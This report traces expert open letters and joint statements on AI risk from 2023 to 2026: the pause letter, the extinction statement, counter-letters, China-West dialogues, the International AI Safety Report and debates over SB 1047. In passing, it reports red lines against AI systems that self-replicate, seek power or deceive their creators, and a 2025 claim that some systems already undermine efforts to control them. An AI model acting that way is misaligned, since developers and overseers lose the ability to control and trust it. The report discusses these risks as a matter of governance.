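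The AAAI leaders did not mention a pause, extinction or FLI, so readers have to infer what they thought of FLI's letter. They asked governments to pay for academic research on large models and to "insightfully regulate applications", and asked companies to give universities access to their systems. The funding and access would have benefited academic researchers, including many of the AAAI leaders. Regulating applications means controlling how people use AI, for instance in hiring or medicine, whereas FLI wanted to control the training of models, which is a much greater restriction on developers. Bart Selman, a former AAAI president, signed both letters, which was consistent because neither rules out the other's proposals.

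### Could a pause have worked?

Many critics thought the demand was impossible to carry out. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised its own letter (Fortune, 2023). BCS called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. On this view, less responsible developers would catch up while responsible ones stopped.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, refused to sign for related reasons. He argued that only those who agreed to the pause would stop, and that nobody could monitor the rest of the world, including China. He also thought a long moratorium might make things worse, because chips would keep improving and far more people could afford to build dangerous systems and join the race when it ended. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky refused for the opposite reason. He thought the letter asked for too little, and wanted governments to shut down advanced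 AI development indefinitely and be prepared to enforce the ban by military means.

Some people suspected a commercial motive. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis pointed out that pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI while companies that employed some of the signatories improved their own models. Musk's involvement added to the suspicion. His foundation had given FLI about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Tegmark said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that it was not about one company.

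FLI replied to the worry about rivals by saying that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. But it also conceded that the regulations and institutions it wanted would take longer than six months. If so, the pause would have had to be extended, and the objection about rivals would have grown stronger the longer it lasted.

### The six months and the polls

No developer adopted the pause, no government imposed a moratorium, and training of more powerful systems continued. In May, many leading figures who had not signed FLI's letter signed the one-sentence extinction statement, as Meyer reported. By July, Musk had launched xAI to compete with the companies he had asked to pause.

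The signatories who wanted attention got more of what they wanted than those who sought a pause. The week the letter came out, an American policy group asked the Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The Future of Life Institute said that UNESCO had used the letter to press its members to move faster. It is hard to say how much any government did because of the letter, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming officials at the same time.

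Most Americans polled supported a pause. On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent were in favour, with 13 per cent against. In its question, YouGov mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks", but gave no argument against a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group, ran a similar poll of 2,444 adults later that month and showed people messages for and against. Support was 51 per cent and opposition 25 per cent, according to a round-up by AI Impacts. The round-up also lists two more YouGov polls on a six-month pause, with support at 56 and 80 per cent. Differences that large suggest that many respondents had no firm opinion, although supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every poll.

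Public support for a pause has lasted. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in the summer of 2025, 67 per cent of 1,509 American adults favoured pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of American voters backed a proposal in Congress for a pause.

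## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 and the replies to it

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement with just over 350 signatories. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and listed it with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The introduction on the center's page is more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

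### What the 22 words commit a signatory to

Anyone who signs the statement accepts that AI poses some risk of extinction. The statement gives no probability, so a researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign, as can one who puts it at one in two. It also gives no date and does not describe how AI might kill everyone. "Mitigating" the risk could involve anything from research grants to a worldwide ban, and "global priority" does not specify who should do the work or what they should give up for it.

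The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is also ambiguous. Signatories may mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or only that governments should put as much effort into reducing the risk from AI as they put into those other risks. The second is a smaller request than it sounds, because governments have often neglected to prepare for pandemics.

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement with its smaller request in mind. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as putting three serious dangers "in the same bucket", and he thought that matching the effort spent on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to that word. He also said he should learn not to sign group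 statements.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had encouraged those headlines with wording that was not in the statement the signatories signed. It described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the title of its press release, and further down it credited the signatories with "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems.

### How the organisers gathered the names

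David Krueger, a machine learning professor who had studied under Yoshua Bengio, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the statement after raising the subject of extinction for more than a decade. He said the subject was taboo for most of that time, and researchers feared that discussing it would hurt their careers. The Center for AI Safety said in its newsletter that it wrote the statement. Both accounts can be true, but neither identifies who chose the words.

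CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. The sentence then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted the short text to unite experts who disagreed about specific dangers or remedies, so he decided against a "menu of 30 potential interventions". He also wanted to correct a belief, common even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people held such fears.

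The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked every name, so pranksters could not add false ones, as they could with the pause letter. CAIS later opened a public form. A 2024 copy of its page shows that the form asked for a work email address, a title and an affiliation, and had a box for AI scientists to tick. The page divides signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", so the first group may include some people who classified themselves.

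More than 100 AI professors had signed the statement by its release. Hinton and Bengio had also signed, along with the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CAIS advertised three Turing Award winners, but the third, Martin Hellman, won his for cryptography. Signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India. The Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Specialists in nuclear weapons, infectious disease and climate also signed.

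Neither Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, nor any of the company's other leaders had signed. The Decoder's *Existential risk* links Meta's absence to its policy of releasing its models openly. The 2024 copy of the list, however, includes Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI.

### Who signed one text and refused the other

If weaker demands widen a coalition, people who had refused to sign the pause letter should have signed the May statement, and few of the letter's signatories should have dropped out. The first part of this prediction held for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all refused in March but signed in May.

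Hassabis is the clearest case. He objected to the pause itself both before and after signing the statement. He later said that he had thought hard about signing and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he thought credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk. Hinton, who had also not signed the pause letter, is weaker evidence, because he had since left Google and could speak more freely whatever the statement's wording.

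The second half of the prediction was less accurate. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of AI companies, signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. In an interview published by CGTN as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he said he wasn't especially worried about extinction for now, because "the scenarios are not that concrete", but he was worried that companies were building systems they couldn't control very well. He gave the example of someone using AI to manipulate markets, after which the victims might blame the wrong country and start a conflict that ended in nuclear war.

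Marcus could support the pause letter's drastic demand because he didn't have to believe in extinction to want a pause. The May statement's demand was much milder, but signing it meant accepting a more frightening claim. Many people who signed in March would also have had trouble accepting that claim, judging by the interviews in which most signatories rejected the pause letter's most extreme fears. A weaker text attracts more people only if both its demand and its claim are weaker.

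Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak were missing too. Meyer noted their absence but didn't explain it. Musk had warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, so he probably didn't find the statement too strong. CAIS may not have asked him, or he may not have answered.

Others signed both the March pause letter and the extinction statement, including Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Andrew Barto and Phillip Isola. Barto and Isola had told the MIT students why they signed the pause letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had complained about how the pause letter cited her work, signed the extinction statement. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed it too, despite the danger of drawing attention away from the climate. He told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it would act on one of these problems in time.

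The comparison is suggestive but far from controlled, since the two organisers gathered names in different ways. Altman had also changed his public position by then, having asked the US Senate to regulate AI two weeks before the statement's release.

### Were the company heads serving themselves?

Three men competing to build more powerful AI had warned that it might kill everyone, and many commentators suspected their motives. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* called the statement self-serving, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested it might be more hype.

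Some critics suspected that the warning worked as advertising, because a product that could end civilisation would have to be extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers pay for powerful products. Meyer thought the statement exaggerated the technology in this way.

Another criticism was that they wanted rules that would keep competitors out. Altman had backed a government licence for makers of the most advanced models. Roose reported that in a blog post the week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A company with billions of dollars can afford licences and inspections more easily than a start-up can. Marcus asked more bluntly why anyone who believed in existential risk was working on the technology at all.

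The professors who signed are the best answer to these suspicions. Most of them had no product to sell and nothing to gain from licensing, and Hinton had just left his job at Google. But the 2024 list includes professors who also worked for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Among the company heads, DeepMind's founders had helped organise the 2015 safety conference, and Altman and Amodei had gone to Asilomar in 2017. This was long before anyone proposed licences for large models, so they are unlikely to have made up their concern in 2023 to win favourable rules.

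But a sincere belief can also be convenient. AI company leaders often answer Marcus's question by saying that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it should be someone careful. Every competitor can say this about itself and use it to justify going faster. The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are therefore poor evidence of what they would give up to reduce the risk. Their responses to binding rules are better evidence, and they had to respond in 2024, when California considered SB 1047.

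### The complaint about present harms

Emily Bender responded to the statement much as she had to the pause letter. She wanted people to worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI. Meyer feared a moral panic and thought AI was more likely to damage society slowly, as social media had, than to wipe it out.

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan put the case more carefully, in a reply that Schneier quoted with approval. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, governments should give more weight to urgent dangers, such as AI increasing inequality or helping governments and companies to restrict people's freedom. They offered no survey of the signatories, some of whom, including Hinton, had recently concluded that AI smarter than people might be much closer than they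 had thought.

A week after publication, the Center for AI Safety replied that one law could reduce several kinds of harm. It endorsed a proposal from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, to make developers legally liable for the damage their systems do, including through copyright infringement and help with chemical weapons. The center also supported the institute's call for people to be able to override an AI system's decisions. The two groups agree on these points, but that doesn't answer the complaint about attention, because the center had chosen to make the sentence only about extinction and journalists naturally wrote about that.

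### The British computing society's letter

BCS, which has around 70,000 members, began collecting signatures for its counter-letter on 7 June 2023 and published it on 18 July. It wanted to counter "AI doom" before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. The letter opens with the claim that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". BCS adds that AI will be a "transformative force for good" if people make the right critical decisions about it, and proposes that Britain lead the world in professional and technical standards.

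BCS's *The future of AI* gives a total of 1,374 signatories by 14 July and lists a selection of those who agreed to be named. They include the Oxford philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, the Edinburgh professor of automated reasoning Alan Bundy, and the entrepreneur Kenneth Olisa. Many held posts at BCS, among them its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, and the chair of its council. The list includes several well-known AI academics but nobody from the companies building the largest models.

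Parmar said the letter showed that the technology community didn't believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", and the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* repeated the claim about the British technology community. The signatures are too few to support that claim, since their number equals less than 2 per cent of BCS's membership. BCS also printed only some of the names, whereas CAIS published its signatories' names and positions.

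The two texts also disagree less than the headlines implied. Most signatories of the extinction statement would accept that AI could do great good if everyone made the right decisions, but they were worried about what would happen if someone didn't. The BCS letter addresses that worry only in its opening denial, for which it gives no argument.

Parmar wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. BCS favoured regulating how people use AI rather than the technology itself. BCS sets standards for computing professionals and awards them chartered status, so it stood to gain from the licensing of individuals, much as large companies stood to gain from the licensing of models. Critics who questioned Altman's motives could have questioned those of BCS on the same grounds.

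### Openness as another "global priority"

At the end of October 2023, as the British summit began, a different coalition published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, hosted by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The signatories called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" in AI and wrote that this needs to be "a global priority", the phrase CAIS had used about reducing the risk of extinction. More than 1,500 people signed in the first week, and the total is now 1,821.

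Several people who had not signed the May statement signed this one. They included LeCun and Joelle Pineau from Meta, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, and Arthur Mensch from the French company Mistral, which, like Meta, released its models for anyone to download. Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, who study the harm AI does to disadvantaged groups, also signed, as did Narayanan, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and a French government minister. Companies and their frequent critics had joined in opposing closed, proprietary AI.

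The signatories conceded that criminals can abuse open models and that some users will deploy them badly. They argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight corporate control could protect society. Open models, they said, would let outside researchers study the dangers, help regulators monitor large systems and make it easier for new companies to compete.

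Mark Surman of Mozilla and a fellow signatory explained the timing in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They believed some people were using the fear of extinction to justify rules that would shut down open-source AI. They particularly objected to licences for large language models because they expected licensing to concentrate power. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) similarly urged governments not to outlaw open-source software or stifle its development.

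Hassabis answered the case for openness by asking what would stop bad actors from repurposing an open model, and said there was no solution. A company can withdraw a dangerous model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The Mozilla signatories relied on experience with ordinary open-source software, which is only a partial guide. Users of that software can install a corrected version when someone finds a flaw, but a person who wants to misuse a model will keep the old copy. However, the models available in 2023 were far from being able to cause extinction, and restricting them would have immediately harmed researchers and small companies.

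Meta and Mistral had a commercial interest in the outcome, so the suspicion about Altman applies to them too. The signatories also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, and like CAIS, they kept their coalition together by leaving out the details.

Schneier also signed this statement, five months after telling himself to avoid such things, as did Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. Signing both was consistent, since a person can think AI poses a grave danger and also think open research is a good way to reduce it. The two coalitions clashed over policies that the extinction statement doesn't mention.

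### What officials did with the sentence

The statement's brevity made it easy to quote, and political leaders used it. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it on Twitter and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this". In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament.

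The statement's effect on the White House is more doubtful. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction only months before a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk from AI. But the White House released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier that month, so the administration had already heard from the most powerful signatories in person.

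Britain's summit in November is a more plausible example of the statement's influence. Concerns about existential risk dominated its early planning, as Mozilla's post complained, and Sunak had publicly responded to the statement. But he had also been talking to the AI companies directly, and GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google had all made news that spring. Nobody can separate the statement's effect from these other influences. Nobody can measure whether governments complied with it either, because it contains no specific request.

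Hassabis thought the statement had done what its signatories wanted, because anyone who cited LeCun to dismiss the whole debate would now hear that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies thought it worth having. In a 2025 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety likewise said the statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, unlike FLI's call for a pause. Krueger, who initiated the statement, has since gone much further. He told the Canadian committee that the world still wasn't taking the steps needed to prevent extinction, and asked for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development.

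## Agreement by negotiation: the China-West scientists' dialogues and the International AI Safety Report

Nearly everyone who signed the pause letter or the extinction statement signed a text that someone else had written. Since autumn 2023, some of them have also taken part in two slower processes in which the participants write the text together. One is a series of closed meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The other is the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments.

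### Who meets and who pays

Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang, of Tsinghua University, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. The research non-profit FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation.

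The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now runs the dialogues. It started as a project within FAR.AI and had become a separate non-profit by May 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). According to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. One of its funders, the Packard Foundation, lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 on its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page. However, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, was a partner for the 2025 meeting, so the dialogues are not entirely separate from AI developers.

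The groups are small, growing from 19 signatories in 2023 to 32 in 2025, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Only four of the first 19 held posts at Chinese institutions, but 13 of the 24 signatories at the second meeting, in Beijing, came from China.

Several of the Chinese participants have political connections. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan as key policy entrepreneurs, and Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The 2025 signatories included two people from a research academy that advises the Chinese government and helps set technical standards.

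Company employees sign too. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the last two statements, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, signed the last one. None of the four lists includes anyone identified as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

### How the scientists reach a text

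In Beijing, the participants spent the first day discussing research and possible regulation, and then agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The Venice meeting in September 2024 followed the same order. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the scientists wrote their statement in the first half, and former heads of state and other policy experts then joined to hear it. Politicians therefore comment on a text the scientists have already settled. The organisers publish each statement in English and Chinese.

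The dialogues' website doesn't include earlier drafts or describe a voting rule like Asilomar's 90 per cent threshold, so outsiders can't tell which proposals failed or how hard the participants argued.

The signatures also don't show exactly who attended the meetings. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 appears to have been his first to China, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation. If so, he must have joined the Beijing meeting remotely or agreed to the text from home. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting but isn't on its list of signatories, although two of his researchers are. He may have had an institutional reason for not signing, or may have disagreed with something. The lists also include organisers, such as the four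 Venice signatories who worked for the Safe AI Forum.

### From general warnings to verifiable limits

The first statement is the broadest. Its signatories wrote that "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance is critical" to avoid unacceptable risks to humanity. They wanted governments to register the most capable models and require independent audits, and developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes Bengio and Russell on what developers should have to prove. Bengio wanted them to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training a system, and Russell added that if they couldn't, they shouldn't be able to build or deploy it.

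Five months later, in Beijing, the scientists agreed on specific prohibitions, which they called red lines. They said nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators. They also ruled out systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories compared the task to the cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war between the superpowers.

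A prohibition like this requires proof, because a developer can promise that a system won't deceive anyone without being able to show it. In Venice, the scientists proposed requiring developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which prints the statement, includes a proposal for an international body to coordinate standards. Countries could enforce the standards by denying market access to developers that broke them. The scientists also called for emergency preparedness agreements between states, and for research into how to check the safety claims of developers and governments.

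The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before China's main AI conference. Its signatories called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that other countries can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI found much of this familiar from earlier statements, but noticed that the scientists no longer placed the danger largely in the future. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' attempts to control them, and gave examples. Experimenters often have to build artificial situations to bring out such behaviour, so the examples are stronger evidence of capability than of propensity.

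The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026. Over the first four, the demands became more practical. The scientists first asked for cooperation, then said what developers must never build, and then turned to how to verify compliance. Many participants returned, so each group could build on the previous statement. The four conveners and the law professor Gillian Hadfield signed all four statements. This overlap also makes the series weaker evidence of a growing consensus, since some of the fourth statement's signatories had already signed the earlier ones.

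### The same network in *Science*

In May 2024, between the Beijing and Venice meetings, the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The first three of its 25 authors were Bengio, Hinton and Yao. Nine of the 25 have signed at least one of the dialogues' statements.

The 25 researchers acknowledged that experts had warned of extreme risks without agreeing on how to manage them. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, the same share that the Ditchley signatories had requested from developers. They also wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their systems were safe, and governments to adopt rules that would tighten automatically as AI reached certain capabilities and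 relax if progress slowed.

The people behind the article, the dialogues and later texts overlap so much that the documents can't count as separate confirmations. In May 2026, scientists met in Singapore to produce another joint document, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, with Casper and Mindermann (2026) as lead writers. Eight of the 14 members of its steering committee had signed a statement from the dialogues. Sören Mindermann also co-wrote the *Science* article and advised Bengio on the International AI Safety Report.

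### Have the dialogues influenced governments?

Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy. As a convener, he has an interest in thinking so. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), similarly credits unofficial expert talks, including those at Ditchley and in Beijing, with informing later official negotiations. It is much harder to trace a specific rule to any one statement.

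The scientists have gained access to powerful people. Before the 2025 conference in Shanghai, Hinton and Yao met the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who belongs to the Politburo, the group of 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI. But Concordia AI thought his main messages were much like the previous year's.

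The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that China's regulators concentrate on information security and on keeping politically sensitive material out of what AI generates. Proposals about losing control of AI are therefore unlikely to make much progress with them, it says, while joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons has better prospects. If so, the Beijing red lines on weapons and cyberattacks have a better chance than those on self-improvement and deception, which are closer to the scientists' main concern.

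### How the International AI Safety Report works

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after its AI safety summit in November 2023. The government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat and will do so until the participating countries agree on a permanent home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) page.

The 30 countries invited to the summit, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, can each nominate someone to an expert advisory panel. The UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* shows that Brazil chose a professor and Canada its chief science adviser, while Australia had yet to name anyone in July 2025. Panel members advise Bengio and promote the findings at home. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do not list the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based,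 among the nominators for the second edition.

The panel can't veto anything, so a government that dislikes a sentence in the AI report has to persuade the writers to change it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, drawn up for the first report, gives the chair the final say on that report's scope, writers and wording. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

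For the 2026 edition, Bengio led a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and decided which changes to make, revising "where appropriate".

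The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio, or of the governments that support it, so contributing to it is different from signing an open letter. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who had publicly disagreed about how much weight to give the risk of extinction, were both senior advisers. Their participation is evidence that they thought the project was worth their time, but not that they agreed with any particular finding.

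### Recording disagreement

The International AI Safety Report can describe a dispute where a letter's organiser would leave the point vague. The 2026 edition, for instance, says that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages.

Bengio and colleagues treat the speed of progress in a similar way. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI begins to speed up AI research. This range includes the forecasts of both sceptics and people who expect superintelligence within a few years. To make the range more useful, they added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

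Descriptions like these leave out how many experts hold each view and who they are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* instead suggests letting an advisory council add dissenting opinions to a UN report as footnotes, but change the text itself only with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. Readers would see which objections remained, though council members with political motives could also fill a report with footnotes.

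### Complaints about emphasis and authorship

Irish experts objected that early drafts of the first report paid too little attention to human rights. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* that the team in Britain had dealt with the objection in later versions. He added that Susan Leavy, an Irish specialist in AI ethics, had joined the core writing group. Here, at least, a reviewer's complaint changed both the text and the authorship, which people who sign a finished letter can't do.

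Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered, but kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. AI ethics researchers had complained that the extinction statement drew attention away from the kinds of harm they omitted. The writers answer that the UN's scientific panel can cover these broader subjects, and that a narrower report can examine uncertain dangers more rigorously. This division of labour is reasonable, but a minister who reads only the report or only the UN panel's work will get a partial picture.

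The choice of writers is open to criticism too. Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, had the authority to appoint them, and several came from organisations concerned with extreme risks, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI appears to have been the only one of the 33 from an institution outside Europe and North America. But the writers also included Sayash Kapoor, who has worked with Narayanan on sceptical accounts of AI forecasts, and the advisers included Yao, Zhang and several researchers known mainly for work on present harms. Yann LeCun was not among the contributors or the named reviewers. The breadth of the team makes it unlikely that one school of thought controlled the text, but Bengio, whose position is known, still decides what goes in.

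### The United Nations panel

The UN has since created a scientific body with a broader membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly established it in 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The members come from every UN region and serve in a personal capacity, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each government chooses its own nominee for Bengio's advisory panel, but the Assembly voted on the UN members as a group. The UN members also write their panel's reports rather than advise on them.

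Bengio co-chairs this panel too, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, who had signed Mozilla's statement on openness. Its two Chinese members are less closely connected to the dialogues. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes both as oriented towards the industrial use of AI and capacity-building, and one, Jian Wang, has signed none of the dialogues' four statements.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report describes a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. The panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026), and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

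Critics have questioned how readers can judge the independence of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* calls for itemised public declarations of each member's interests, and notes that the European Medicines Agency already publishes such declarations in a searchable database. It would be reasonable to ask the same of the dialogues, where company employees sign alongside academics, and of most open letters.

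### Negotiating compared with collecting signatures

Negotiation gives participants a chance to work out details. The scientists in Beijing and Venice had to decide which systems to forbid and who should check compliance. The dialogues also let well-connected Chinese scientists help write the text. A Chinese official may take a proposal more seriously if Yao, Xue and Fu helped write it than if they had only signed an American organisation's letter.

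Negotiation at Asilomar produced a mostly bland text, but in the dialogues about 30 people agreed to prohibitions far stricter than anything in the extinction statement, partly because the organisers had invited people who already took extreme risks seriously. The International AI Safety Report drew on more than 100 experts and had to be useful to governments with conflicting policies, and it makes no policy recommendations. How bland a text becomes seems to depend more on how varied the participants are than on whether they negotiate. A strict text from a selected group is therefore weaker evidence of what the wider field believes.

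Negotiation is also slow. The pause letter appeared within weeks of GPT-4, but planning for the 2026 International AI Safety Report began a year before publication. The UN panel's first full report will appear about two years after the General Assembly created the panel. AI changes a good deal in that time. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents can now complete far longer tasks.

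## Rival expert letters over California's SB 1047 and what followed

By 2024, hundreds of experts had signed general warnings about AI or replies to them. That summer, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would impose specific legal duties on AI developers. Many people who had endorsed the same vague sentence about extinction disagreed about whether to support the bill.

### What the bill required

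State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its sponsors. The bill's text, as recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", defined as mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI commits largely on its own. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, required yearly independent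 audits from 2026, and protected whistleblowers.

The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024) summarised the liability rules. A developer might have to pay damages if the harm was severe enough, the model was above the size threshold, nobody could have done the same harm with a search engine or a weaker model, and the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

### Who signed for and against

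The best-known letter in favour came from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), dated 7 August, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". It pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and wouldn't need a licence.

All four also signed the longer academics' letter, which has about 80 signatories, nearly half of them doctoral students. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed it under their university titles. Several signatories from other states mentioned a degree from Berkeley or Stanford, presumably because the letter was for California's governor.

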